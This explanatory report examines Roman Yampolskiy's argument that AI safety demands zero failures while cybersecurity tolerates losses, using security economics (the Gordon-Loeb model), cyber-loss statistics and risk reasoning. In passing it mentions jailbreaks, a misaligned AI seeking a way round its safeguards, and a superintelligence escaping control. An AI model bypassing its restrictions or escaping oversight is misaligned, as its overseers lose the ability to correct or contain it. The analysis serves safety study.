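# Cybersecurity and AI safety: tolerated losses versus the demand for zero failures

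## The claim and its terms

Cybersecurity is the practice of protecting computers, networks and data from people who want to steal, alter or disable them. AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers have tried for years to apply techniques from the first field to the second. Security specialists accept that some attacks will succeed. In 2016 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that this approach cannot be applied to general AI, meaning AI that can do any kind of work. He thinks even one successful attack would be unacceptable with such a system.

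According to Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), cybersecurity aims to "reduce the number of successful attacks on the system", whereas AI safety has to "make sure zero attacks succeed in bypassing the safety mechanisms". In this report, the zero-failure requirement means that no attack or error may ever get past the safety mechanisms of a general AI system. It widens the paper's aim for AI safety to cover mistakes as well as attacks. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker say in the abstract that nobody can reach such a level of performance. (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, appears to be a joke, since Yampolskiy thanks his funders as "the author", in the singular.)

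This broadening fits the paper, because its evidence consists of mistakes. Its timeline of AI failures runs from 1959, when the General Problem Solver program could not solve real-world problems, to 2016, when a self-driving car had a deadly accident and a Twitter chatbot began posting abusive messages. Yampolskiy left out failures caused by hacking or other deliberate acts. He generalises from the list that an AI built to do X will eventually fail to do X.

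Security engineers reason about three things, which Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) name in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*: an asset worth protecting, an adversary who wants to get at it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in. For an online shop, these might be customers' card numbers, a thief and an out-of-date server. Engineers try to preserve confidentiality (only the right people read the data), integrity (nobody alters it unnoticed) and availability (the system works when its owner needs it). They close the weaknesses they can find, make the rest harder to exploit, and watch for intruders who get in anyway. They judge their success by whether breaches become fewer and smaller.

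AI safety, as Yampolskiy uses the term, concerns control over a machine that may be at least as clever as its makers. A safety mechanism is anything meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its outputs, or running it on a computer with no network connection. A safety failure is an event in which such a mechanism does not do its job, whether or not harm follows. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, adopt a similar definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They distinguish a failure, which is an event, from an error, which is a standing condition that may lead to one. For example, a badly written filter is an error as soon as someone installs it, but a failure occurs only when the filter lets through something it should have blocked.

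The attacker may be a person or the AI itself. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker insist that a safety mechanism that cannot withstand malevolent people is not functional. They describe AI safety research as at least partly an adversarial field, like cryptography. They suggest that a human tester play the part of the AI in early tests.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for the zero-failure requirement takes up one dense paragraph of the 2016 paper. It has four premises and a conclusion, followed by a fifth premise which implies that the requirement cannot be met.

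1. The losses from security failures are tolerable. Someone loses money or privacy, now and then a life, and in most cases the damage is unpleasant and no worse.
2. After a security failure the defender can try again and do better. With a general AI there is one chance to succeed, so nobody gets to learn from failure.
3. Security failures come in degrees, since a break-in may expose only a little data. A general AI is either safe and under control or it is not.
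4. A failure of a general AI could cost everything, for everyone, and might even destroy all biological life in the universe.

So the number of failures has to be zero. But:

5. No security system is perfect. Every one of them fails eventually, a generalisation to which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker give the title "Fundamental Theorem of Security".

So nobody can meet the requirement.

Premise 1, that security losses are tolerable, matters less to the argument than its position suggests. If it were false because some cyberattacks do intolerable damage, the two fields would differ less, but the standard for AI would stay the same. The demand for zero failures rests on premises 2, 3 and 4 together. A weather balloon gets only one launch, yet nobody demands that no balloon ever fail, because a lost balloon is cheap. And if a general AI could do limitless damage but tended to fail first in small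 and recoverable ways, its builders could learn from those failures and reserve their strictest standard for the ones they could not survive.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also leave a step of their argument unstated. They write that a single failure "may" bring about an existential catastrophe, without giving a probability. That possibility is a good reason to want failures to be very rare, but demanding that they never happen requires the further premise that no chance of losing everything is acceptable, however small. Yampolskiy comes close to stating this premise in a passage quoted by the writer Claire Berlinski in *Is the AI control problem insoluble?* (2023). He says that the best people can hope for is safer AI, and that AI that is less than 100 percent safe is not safe enough where the survival of humanity is concerned. A reader who does not accept this premise can grant the first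 four and still ask only for a near-zero target, a stated failure rate that is tiny but above zero, such as one in a billion per hour.

In another passage that Berlinski reproduces, Yampolskiy says that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this is a lot better than doing nothing. This can be reconciled with premise 3, on which a general AI is either safe or unsafe, if "safer" describes the odds and premise 3 describes the outcome, just as a weighted coin still lands either heads or tails. On that reading, though, premise 3 gives no reason to prefer zero risk to near-zero risk, since it allows for better and worse odds. The conclusions of the 2016 paper also allow for them, since Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that the most anyone will end up with is a "probabilistically safe system".

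### Which systems the argument covers

A narrow AI works in only one domain. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which cannot sort mail and would not learn to by watching someone do it. A general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can change domains without a redesign. They compare it to the average person, who can work as a cook, a driver or a babysitter after a little instruction. A human-level AI can do roughly the range of intellectual work a person can, and a superintelligence is far more capable than people in nearly every domain.

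Yampolskiy and Spellchecker exempt narrow AI from the argument because they judge its failures to be about as serious as ordinary security failures, so the ordinary standard is enough. This exemption makes it important to know which kind of system a project will produce, and they call separating narrow projects from potentially general ones an open problem of fundamental importance.

Yampolskiy still made this distinction ten years later. At a forum in Seoul in 2026, he said that a narrow system usually fails within its limited task, while a general agent can fail in many more ways (Viet Nam News, *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks*, 2026). This concerns the variety of failures, but premise 4 depends on their size, and a system with few ways to fail can still do great damage. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) describes an AI that surpasses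 the best humans across virtually every branch of hacking and computer defence. If such a system could do nothing else, it would be narrow by the Deep Blue test, but few people would call the damage it could do moderate.

In the 2016 paper, the claims about general AI shift between AGI and superintelligence within a few sentences. First "AGI" makes failure fundamentally different, then a single failure of "a superintelligent system" may be an existential event, then the failure of an "AGI Safety mechanism" means everyone loses everything, and finally the choice between safe and unsafe concerns a superintelligence again. But by the paper's own definition, an AGI might be no more capable than a cook who can also drive, and one such agent would not obviously threaten all life in the universe. The paper's remarks on testing distinguish the two levels more carefully, allowing for some testing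 with a human stand-in while AI remains at human levels, but only one test run ever beyond them. This supports the one-chance claim in premise 2 for superintelligence and leaves it open for human-level systems.

Yampolskiy has noticed the same slippage in other people. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he recalls that AGI used to mean a system that could work in any domain a human could, and complains that people now use it to mean superintelligence. He then offers a stricter definition of his own, under which a truly general intelligence could learn to talk to dogs and humans do not qualify. He says existing systems were already smarter than the average human when averaged over common human tasks, so AGI had arrived by the old definition. He also suspects that every large language model had been made to misbehave. Together, these remarks imply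 that AGI in the old sense had already failed many times and civilisation had carried on. Premises 2 and 4 must therefore be about something stronger.

When Fridman presses him on the gap between a misbehaving chatbot and a catastrophe, he answers that damage is proportionate to capability, so today's systems can do only limited harm when they fail. This is easier to defend than a border between narrow and general AI. It also means that ordinary security's tolerance for losses has no obvious point at which it should give way to a demand for zero failures.

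### The claim after 2016

*Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), published in the journal *Foresight*, aims to explain how intelligent systems fail and how AI safety differs from cybersecurity. It repeats the sentence about zero attacks word for word two years later, along with the admission that the goal is unachievable.

The relation between the two fields did change in the next version. Scott and Yampolskiy define AI safety as "an extreme subset of cybersecurity", but the sentence they quote in support is the old one, which contrasted the two. If AI safety is a kind of cybersecurity, premise 5 applies to it without further argument, because whatever is true of all security systems is true of it. But the first three premises then describe most of cybersecurity, not all of it. Their definition of cybersecurity also makes the classification odd, because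 it concerns protection against events that separate actual control of property from legal ownership, and human extinction does not fit easily under that definition.

A year later, Yampolskiy tightened the link again in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he holds that AI safety reduces to perfect security for all cyberinfrastructure, including every present and future device and program, and that perfect security is impossible. In computer science, one problem reduces to another if a solution to the second would also solve the first, as the 2016 paper correctly explains. So the reduction, if it holds, shows that perfect security would be enough for AI safety. The pessimistic conclusion requires that AI safety also need perfect security, which the reduction does not show, since an easier route might exist.

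The 2024 interview has the plainest statement of premise 2. Yampolskiy tells the Lex Fridman Podcast that when somebody hacks your account, you get a new password and a new credit card and move on, but with existential risks you get one chance. He also makes the requirement stricter in two ways. Asked about the next hundred years, he replies that this amounts to asking for the most complex software ever written to have zero bugs on the first try and to keep having zero bugs for a century or more. He compares such a "perpetual safety machine" to a perpetual motion machine. First, the requirement now has a duration, so a system's good behaviour on its first day is very little evidence that it meets the requirement. Second, the requirement now covers all bugs, whereas the 2016 version covered only attacks that get past a safety mechanism. Most bugs in ordinary software, such as a misspelt menu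 item, have nothing to do with a safety mechanism. Zero bugs is therefore a far stricter demand than the argument from catastrophe supports, and the 2016 wording is the better one to test.

By September 2026, Yampolskiy was saying on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that general superintelligence must be permanently banned, a policy he had thought unworkable ten years before.

### Dividing safety from security by intent

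Yampolskiy distinguishes AI safety from cybersecurity by how much harm a failure can do. The more common test is whether anyone intended the harm, and Lin and colleagues set it out in detail. They define AI safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes, and AI security as resilience against intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A self-driving car that drives well in normal conditions may be safe in this sense but still insecure if a stranger can take over its controls by radio.

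Their best illustration of how a defence against accidents can fail against an opponent comes from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch accidental damage, she attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it from what he receives. If noise has changed the message, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. But if Eve intercepts the message and alters it on purpose, she can compute a matching checksum for her version, and Bob will notice nothing. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, a number that depends on a secret key as well as on the message. Eve doesn't have the key, so she cannot produce a valid code.

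Lin and colleagues also explain why so many people use "AI safety" to cover both safety and security. From the mid-2000s the term was used mainly by researchers worried about hypothetical superintelligent systems, who took it to mean protecting humanity from such a machine, whatever the cause of the danger. This broad usage persisted as the list of risks grew, and the International AI Safety Report of 2025, an intergovernmental survey of the science, counts malicious use of AI as a safety matter. Yampolskiy's usage comes from this older tradition. Under the intent test, his sentence about zero successful attacks would be about AI security, and his timeline of blunders would be evidence about AI safety.

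Both tests are needed because failures that differ in intent can do similar harm. A stolen password and a misread X-ray can be equally damaging, though only the theft is deliberate. A superintelligence could escape control through a design mistake or be deliberately set loose by a terrorist, and either event could destroy everything. Scott and Yampolskiy classify failures on separate scales for consequences and intent, with intent ranging from accidental through negligent and intentional to malicious.

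The choice of test affects what counts as a failure. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. According to *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), someone with a security outlook can regard the broken restriction itself as a failure, even if the harm that a jailbroken model does today is moderate, while someone with a safety outlook looks at the harm. Yampolskiy's requirement allows no bypasses, so it counts failures as the security outlook does, but he justifies it by the size of a harm that most bypasses do not cause.

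An AI that works against its own restraints is hard to classify by the intent test. Lin and colleagues list only human adversaries (hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders), and they place misaligned objectives, up to and including existential threats, under safety. If faulty training gave a system a goal that its makers never wanted, and the system then looked for a way round its safeguards, the harm would be unintended and so count as an accident. Yet the engineer would be facing an adversary rather than random noise. The choice of defences depends less on whether a human wished the harm than on whether the source of the threat can study the defence and respond to it. By that measure, the machine in Yampolskiy's argument belongs with security. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker remark in a footnote that an adversarial situation with a superintelligence is the last thing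 anyone wants, but that people may have no choice.

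## How security engineering decides which losses to accept

Yampolskiy's first premise is that people can live with the losses from security failures. Security engineers do live with many of them, but they have methods for choosing which ones. These methods allow frequent failures where little is at stake and very few where the stakes are high. A strict standard for a dangerous system would therefore not, by itself, depart from ordinary security practice.

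### Accepting a risk on purpose

Most of the methods start from expected loss, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Suppose an online shop has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing $50,000 to a thief who steals card numbers. Its expected loss is $5,000 a year. A security product that costs $1,000 a year and halves the chance of theft cuts the expected loss by $2,500, so the owner should buy it. A second product with the same price and effect cuts it by another $1,250, so it is also worth buying. A third would cut it by only $625, so the owner should stop at two and accept the remaining one-in-forty chance of theft each year, which engineers call the residual risk.

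In large organisations, someone has to decide formally which losses to accept. NIST (2024), the US government's standards institute, describes a risk management strategy as covering how much risk an organisation will tolerate and how it intends to assess, respond to and monitor risk. When a system is ready, NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* requires a senior official to determine whether the risk of operating it is acceptable, using documents that include the security and privacy plan, the assessment reports and a plan of action with milestones. An earlier draft of NIST's guidance made this explicit acceptance the last step before a system goes into operation, whatever order an organisation chose for the other tasks. An official who insisted on zero risk would never authorise any system, but officials can refuse, and may well refuse a risk to a weapons laboratory that they would accept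 for a staff canteen.

Security engineers accept that some attacks will succeed, and they plan for them. Many design a network as if an intruder were already inside, a practice called assuming breach. They divide the network into compartments so that a stolen payroll password does not open the customer database. They record activity on each machine, look for anything unusual, and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. After an attack, they ask how long the intruder went unnoticed and how soon the business was running again.

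*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. The first list includes the old saying that an attacker needs only one success, and the second includes the claim that an attacker has to penetrate every defence. Both can be true in a network designed on the assumption that intruders will get in. One success gets an intruder into the network, but reaching the customer database takes several more, and each gives the defender another chance to notice. Even crude containment can help. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) describes how, during the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that had not yet been infected heard about the victims and switched off their computers by hand.

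Detection and recovery work only if damage spreads slowly enough for somebody to step in and there is an earlier state to go back to. Ordinary security does not always meet the second condition. A backup can restore a deleted database, but it cannot make a stolen copy secret again. People tolerate such irreversible losses because they are usually small.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The shop owner's reasoning works for any number of security products. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, turned it into a formula for a firm that wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list, over a single period.

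Let *v* be the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. Let *L* be the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that anybody attacks. To keep the example simple, take the attack as certain, so that *L* is just the loss. The expected loss without further spending is then *vL*. If the firm spends *z* dollars, the probability of a breach falls from *v* to some lower value *S(z)*, and the firm's net benefit is

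(*v* − *S(z)*) × *L* − *z*

The first part is the expected loss that the firm avoids, and the second is what it pays. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it. The firm should therefore keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which in calculus is the condition

−*S′(z)* × *L* = 1

To get an actual amount, the firm needs a formula for *S(z)*. One that Gordon and Loeb allow is *S(z)* = *v* / (*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. If *a* is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 cuts the probability of a breach to a half of what it was, $200,000 cuts it to a third, and $300,000 to a quarter. Putting this formula into the condition gives

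*avL* / (*az* + 1)² = 1, and so *z* = (√(*avL*) − 1) / *a*

Suppose that *v* is 0.5, *a* is 0.00001, and a breach would cost $2 million. Then *avL* is 10, its square root is about 3.16, and the firm should spend about $216,000. That spending lowers the probability of a breach from 50 percent to 0.5/3.16, or about 16 percent. The firm should accept the remaining risk because each further dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

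If the loss is $2 billion and everything else stays the same, *avL* is 10,000 and its square root is 100. The firm should then spend $9.9 million, which leaves a breach probability of 0.5 percent. The larger loss alone changes the target under the same rule from lax to fairly strict.

Putting the best spending back into the formula for *S(z)* gives the breach probability that the firm should accept, √(*v*/(*aL*)). This probability falls slowly as the loss grows, since the loss must be ten thousand times larger to justify making breaches a hundred times rarer. It is above zero for any finite loss. Although breaches become rarer, the expected loss that the firm accepts still rises, from about $316,000 in the first case to $10 million in the second.

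These answers don't include zero risk partly because Gordon and Loeb assume that no finite amount of money can make a vulnerable set of information perfectly secure. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* drops this assumption and considers threats that a firm can remove completely for a fixed price *b*. In Willemson's formula, the breach probability is *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k* until spending reaches *b*, and zero from then on. Suppose *k* = 3, *v* is still 0.5, perfect security costs $1 million, and a breach would cost $20 million. With no spending, the expected loss is $10 million. Yet the firm should spend only about $817,000 and accept a breach probability of 0.3 percent, because spending the remaining $183,000 would reduce the expected loss by less than that. A firm that counts only expected losses will therefore accept some risk even in some cases where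 it could pay to remove the risk completely.

### What the model leaves open

The rule's strictness depends heavily on the formula for *S(z)*. Gordon and Loeb also give a second family of formulas, *S(z)* = *v*^(*az* + 1). With *v* at 0.5 and the same value of *a*, each $100,000 spent halves the breach probability, however low it already is. The table compares the two formulas, and its last two rows cover a near-zero target, a breach probability of one in a billion.

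| | *v* / (*az* + 1) | *v*^(*az* + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Best spending for a $2 million loss | $216,000 | $279,000 |
| Breach probability left | 16% | 7% |
| Best spending for a $2 billion loss | $9.9 million | $1.3 million |
| Breach probability left | 0.5% | 0.007% |
| Cost of reaching one in a billion | $50 trillion | $2.9 million |
| Loss that would justify going that far | $50 sextillion | $144 trillion |

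The two formulas lead to similar recommendations for the $2 million loss, but their costs for the near-zero target differ by a factor of more than ten million. Whether near-zero failure is affordable therefore depends on how fast extra effort reduces the failure rate when that rate is already low, and the model provides no way to determine this. Willemson points out that there is no reason to think either family of formulas describes any real defence.

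Under the second family, it can also be right to leave very vulnerable information unprotected. With the same value of *a* and a potential loss of $400,000, Gordon and Loeb calculate that the firm should spend nothing if *v* is below about 0.1, because the information is already safe enough, or above about 0.7, because protecting it would cost too much. They give the example of a company trying to sell one of its divisions, where so many people know about the plan that keeping it secret may not be worth the trouble.

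In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb prove that for both of their families of formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 percent. (For the formula in the worked example the ceiling is 25 percent, and the firm with $2 million at stake came close to it with 21.6 percent.) They left open whether the ceiling held for every formula that meets their conditions, and it does not. An article by their own university's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) presented it as a general lesson that a firm should spend only a small fraction of its expected loss. Kjell Hausken was the first to exceed the ceiling, with formulas that depart a good deal from the original conditions. Willemson then showed that spending up to 50 percent can be right within those conditions, and that relaxing one of them slightly brings the figure as close to 100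 percent as anyone likes. For example, if perfect security costs $1 million and the loss would be $2 million, the best amount under the formula with *k* = 3 is about $423,000, or 42 percent of the expected loss. These results leave only the much weaker rule that a firm should not spend more than the loss it expects.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that the loss is finite and below some very large amount, and they write that the model is not meant for national assets or other cases "where a loss could be catastrophic". Their firm is risk-neutral, which means it judges a gamble only by its average result. Such a firm is indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion. Real firms are not indifferent if losing $1 billion would ruin them, and Gordon and Loeb agree that a more cautious firm should spend more on security. The $2 billion example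 therefore suits only a company that could survive such a loss. At least in this standard version, the economics of tolerated loss was not meant to cover the losses that Yampolskiy is worried about.

### How large cyber losses get

Whether security losses are tolerable depends partly on their size. Two attacks within six weeks in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused more than $10 billion of economic harm and disrupted critical services worldwide, according to *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, a Blavatnik School of Government essay by Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. He attributes WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia.

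Cyberattacks have probably killed people as well. The same essay cites a University of Minnesota estimate that ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. The number is uncertain because the patients were already critically ill, and official statistics in most developed countries tend to attribute no deaths to cyberattacks. Lohn reports that many writers regard the effects of cyber operations as historically small and reversible. Losses on this scale fit the premise for a whole society, though not for the patients.

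But past losses may be a poor guide to the largest loss still to come. Statisticians study very large losses by fitting a curve to the sizes of past events and examining its tail, the part that covers the rare, largest ones. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, did this for 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States, in which personal identities such as credit card or social security numbers were stolen or exposed. Above about 70,000 identities, the probability that an incident involves at least *V* identities falls in proportion to 1/*V*^0.7 (±0.1 on the exponent). The exponent was the same for companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, and it stayed the same while the number of incidents rose sharply and then levelled off.

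An exponent of 0.7 means that incidents ten times larger are only about five times rarer, so together they do about twice the damage. Incidents of around ten million identities therefore contribute about twice as much to the total as incidents of around one million, and incidents of around a hundred million contribute twice as much again. If this pattern continued without limit, the average loss would be infinite. The average of a real list of incidents is always finite, but it never stabilizes, because sooner or later a new incident outweighs most of the earlier ones put together. The average converges only if the exponent is above 1, because larger incidents then contribute less and less to the total.

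Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record declines as breaches get larger, so the tail for financial losses could be thinner than the tail for stolen identities. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, used financial losses from a database of operational failures and separated "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, list exponents of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, which they credit to this study and a later one by Eling and Schnell. These exponents imply a tail no thinner than the one for identities. Chen and Wang list the same range for losses from nuclear power accidents.

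*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) has the broadest data. It compares three databases, the largest of which contains 111,253 incidents since 2001, with known financial losses for only 5,789. In most cases, the loss distribution had such a heavy tail that its mean was infinite. The number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades. The typical loss had not grown significantly, because so many of the new incidents were small, but the tail exponent for malicious incidents was falling, which means that extreme losses were becoming more likely relative to smaller ones.

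Other researchers disagree about the average. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, a 2022 paper on a new method for heavy-tailed data, reports an exponent clearly above 1, which implies a finite average. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019), a power law with an upper limit fits the large breaches as well as a lognormal curve, whose tail eventually falls faster than that of any power law. The paper estimates the largest possible breach at tens of billions of records, and breaches of more than one billion had already happened.

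Monetary losses cannot really have an infinite average, since the world contains a finite amount of money. Chen and Wang still defend models with an infinite average, arguing that they often fit the observed losses better, and warn that capping the losses may give varying or misleading results. With an exponent of 0.7, for example, raising the cap tenfold roughly doubles the expected loss. The value of *L* that a security manager uses in the Gordon-Loeb formula would then depend mainly on the choice of cap, and past incidents give little help in choosing one.

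The newest estimate comes from Henderson and colleagues, who used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and identify events that hit more than one organisation. They found over 150 such events, behind more than 5,000 claims. They measured each event by its number of victims, because insurance payments are capped and don't show the full loss, and their fit implies a tail exponent of 0.74. They then extrapolated from the largest event in the data, the breach of the file-transfer program MOVEit, which they treat as a loss of $2 billion. The first two columns below follow their results, and the third divides the loss by the number of years.

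| Loss of at least | Expected once in | Loss per year of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 4 years | $0.5 billion |
| $20 billion | 28 years | $0.7 billion |
| $200 billion | 206 years | $1.0 billion |
| $500 billion | 474 years | $1.1 billion |
| $2 trillion | 906 years | $2.2 billion |

Henderson and colleagues find this encouraging. They point out that natural disasters have caused losses above $200 billion twice in the past twenty years and that insurers coped. But their worst case is $200 billion only because they chose to stop there. The third column keeps rising, so by their own figures, events above $200 billion add more to long-run losses than events below it.

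The estimates are also very uncertain. The 206-year figure has a standard deviation of 621 years because it is extrapolated from only five years of claims. A lognormal curve and a power law with a cutoff both fitted slightly better, but not significantly, and either would make the giant losses rarer. The paper urges "other carriers" to repeat the analysis, so its authors evidently work in insurance and have some interest in cyber risk looking insurable.

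A single company's losses are limited, because it cannot lose more than it has. The rest of the damage falls on customers, suppliers and the public, and the company leaves it out when calculating its expected loss. Eling and colleagues note that the security of a shared system can depend on whichever firm makes the least effort, and they cite an estimate that insurance covers less than a tenth of cyber losses. Accepting a 16 percent chance of a breach may be right for the firm that owns the database but bad for the people listed in it. Premise 1 is easiest to defend when losses fall on whoever accepted them.

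### Why there has been no catastrophe so far

People have been predicting a cyber catastrophe for a long time. As US Defense Secretary, Leon Panetta warned of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor". In *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, a shorter version of his Blavatnik essay, Martin gives three reasons why no such catastrophe has happened. He calls their combination the digital security equilibrium.

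One reason is that people generally do not leave human safety entirely to computers. In August 2023 Britain's air traffic control system suffered a complete, accidental failure. Airlines cancelled and diverted huge numbers of flights, but every plane already in the air landed safely, because pilots could fly manually and controllers had backup communications. Similarly, trains should stop when the signals fail. Martin names healthcare as the exception, and the deaths in the Minnesota estimate occurred in healthcare, which is some evidence that his explanation is right.

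Another is that few attackers have had access to the most destructive tools. Anyone can carry out basic attacks, and young criminals acting alone have stolen money and damaged networks. But an operation like Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, takes years of preparation, skilled people, covert infrastructure and some luck. The states that can manage this also think about the consequences. According to an American assessment that Martin cites, China could launch devastating attacks on US infrastructure, but is unlikely to do so unless the two countries are in a serious confrontation.

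Martin's remaining reason is that attackers and defenders use the same tools. For example, both scan the internet for computers with known weaknesses. When defenders find malicious code, they commonly publish a fix that everyone can use. Attackers have won many times but have never gained comprehensive superiority.

The pilots and the backup radios limit the damage that a successful attack can do, while the scarcity of tools and the strength of defenders affect how often a serious attack succeeds. If tools stopped being scarce but nothing else changed, more flights would be grounded and more ransoms paid, and perhaps more people would die in hospitals, but planes would still land. If people gave up the manual controls as well, the same attacks could kill passengers. Martin considers keeping those controls a straightforward choice, and in his longer essay for the Blavatnik School of Government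 he says it would be "crazy" to entrust human safety entirely to machines that nobody can override. So computer security is only part of what limits cyber losses, because engineers also designed aircraft and railways to be safe when their computers fail.

Martin thinks AI threatens the scarcity of tools most. In his view, it improves some malicious capabilities and makes attacks cheaper and easier, but does not create magical new weapons. The longer essay adds a precedent that does not involve AI. Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, had the power people normally associate with the most capable states, yet it went on sale to a wide range of buyers.

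Martin's second reason involves both skill and restraint, and AI affects them differently. Lohn describes terrorist groups as wanting disruption or destruction and sometimes being relatively well funded, but historically having little technical ability. Lack of skill is therefore what has kept them from serious attacks. An AI system that could carry out a difficult intrusion without expert help would supply that skill without making the groups more cautious. Some criminal gangs are already skilled, and a few even employ off-duty state hackers, but they mostly want money, and a catastrophe wouldn't earn them any. The new danger would come mainly from people who lack the skill of states and have no reason to hold back.

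Access matters here as much as capability, so Lohn considers separately how capable AI systems become and how far anyone can control who uses them, from tightly restricted models to ones that have spread everywhere. The scarcity that Martin describes can continue if a very capable model stays with a few vetted organisations, but it would end if anyone could download that model for free. Defenders would have the model too, and Lohn doesn't think that AI will favour one side across the board. But a hospital with two technicians may not install a fix for months after it is published, and an attacker with a capable model only has to find the hospitals that haven't installed it yet.

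A change in who can attack would also undermine the loss statistics. Extrapolating from past incidents assumes that their causes will stay the same. The claims that Henderson and colleagues studied end in 2024, so they reflect the skills and tools attackers had up to then. If AI has since enabled more people to carry out serious attacks, the study's estimate of 206 years is too long, and nobody can calculate from the old claims by how much.

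## Bounded, very large and unbounded damage

Yampolskiy's fourth premise is that everyone could lose everything if a general AI failed. It combines a prediction that an AI could cause such a loss with a judgement about how to weigh it, and a person can accept either without the other. The judgement is hard to assess because people use "unbounded" to describe the possible damage in at least four senses, and each supports a different conclusion.

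### Four meanings of "unbounded"

Sometimes "unbounded" means only that nobody knows how large the damage could get. An insurer who covers a new kind of accident, for example, can't tell until the claims come in. Even extinction need not be the limit. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy distinguishes existential risk, in which everyone dies, from suffering risk, in which "everyone wishes they were dead". Not knowing the size of a possible loss is a good reason to keep a wide safety margin, expose less to the danger and try to find out more, but none of these measures requires zero failures.

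Other people mean extinction. This loss is vast but finite, so they can still multiply it by a probability. If an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is 8,000 lives. If the same system would probably save 100,000 lives by finding new medicines, someone who counts only expected lives should switch it on. Many people would refuse that gamble, but the expected loss can still be calculated. It falls below one life only if the probability is below one in 8 billion. As with a firm's losses, a larger possible loss justifies tolerating a lower failure rate, but one still above zero.

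A loss of any size can also be irreversible. Yampolskiy gives the small example of somebody burning the only copy of his book. He also imagines AI keeping people alive like animals in a zoo, a permanent loss of control in which nobody has to die. Irreversibility is mainly a reason to wait. Suppose a laboratory could release a system today that has a 90 percent chance of being harmless and bringing benefits worth 200, and a 10 percent chance of doing permanent damage worth 1,000. The expected gain from releasing it is 180 − 100 = 80. If a year of testing would show whether the system is harmless but reduce the benefits to 180, the laboratory should wait, because it would then release only a harmless system and its expected gain would be 0.9 × 180 = 162. If it could repair the damage for 50, it should release the system at once, because the expected gain would be 180 − 5 = 175.

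Taken literally, "unbounded" damage means an infinite loss. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so cutting the chance of the loss from one in two to one in a trillion would not reduce the expected loss. Refusing to build the AI wouldn't reduce it either, because a world without it could still end in a pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid strike. Every option has an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't be used to choose between them.

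One repair is to choose whichever option has the lowest probability of infinite loss, and to consider ordinary gains and losses only to break ties. This gives safety engineers a goal. But the lowest available risk may be well above zero, and following the rule would mean closing every hospital on Earth if that made a one-in-a-trillion risk very slightly smaller.

### Arguments for treating ruin as a special case

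The estimate of 8,000 expected deaths leaves out everybody who would have lived later, whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, about 10^16 people could still live lives of a hundred years each. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Subtracting the 100,000 lives that the new medicines would save hardly changes that total.

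A common reply is that failing to bring someone into existence is not nearly as bad as killing someone, and may not be bad at all. A person who thinks so can give future lives little weight and stay close to the original 8,000. Critics also object that such large numbers let doubtful claims outweigh everything else. Anyone claiming a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction could claim to save 10 million expected lives, which few charities could match. But even by Bostrom's way of counting, the loss is finite. Keeping the expected loss below one life would now require a probability below one in 10^16, which is a far stricter target but still above zero.

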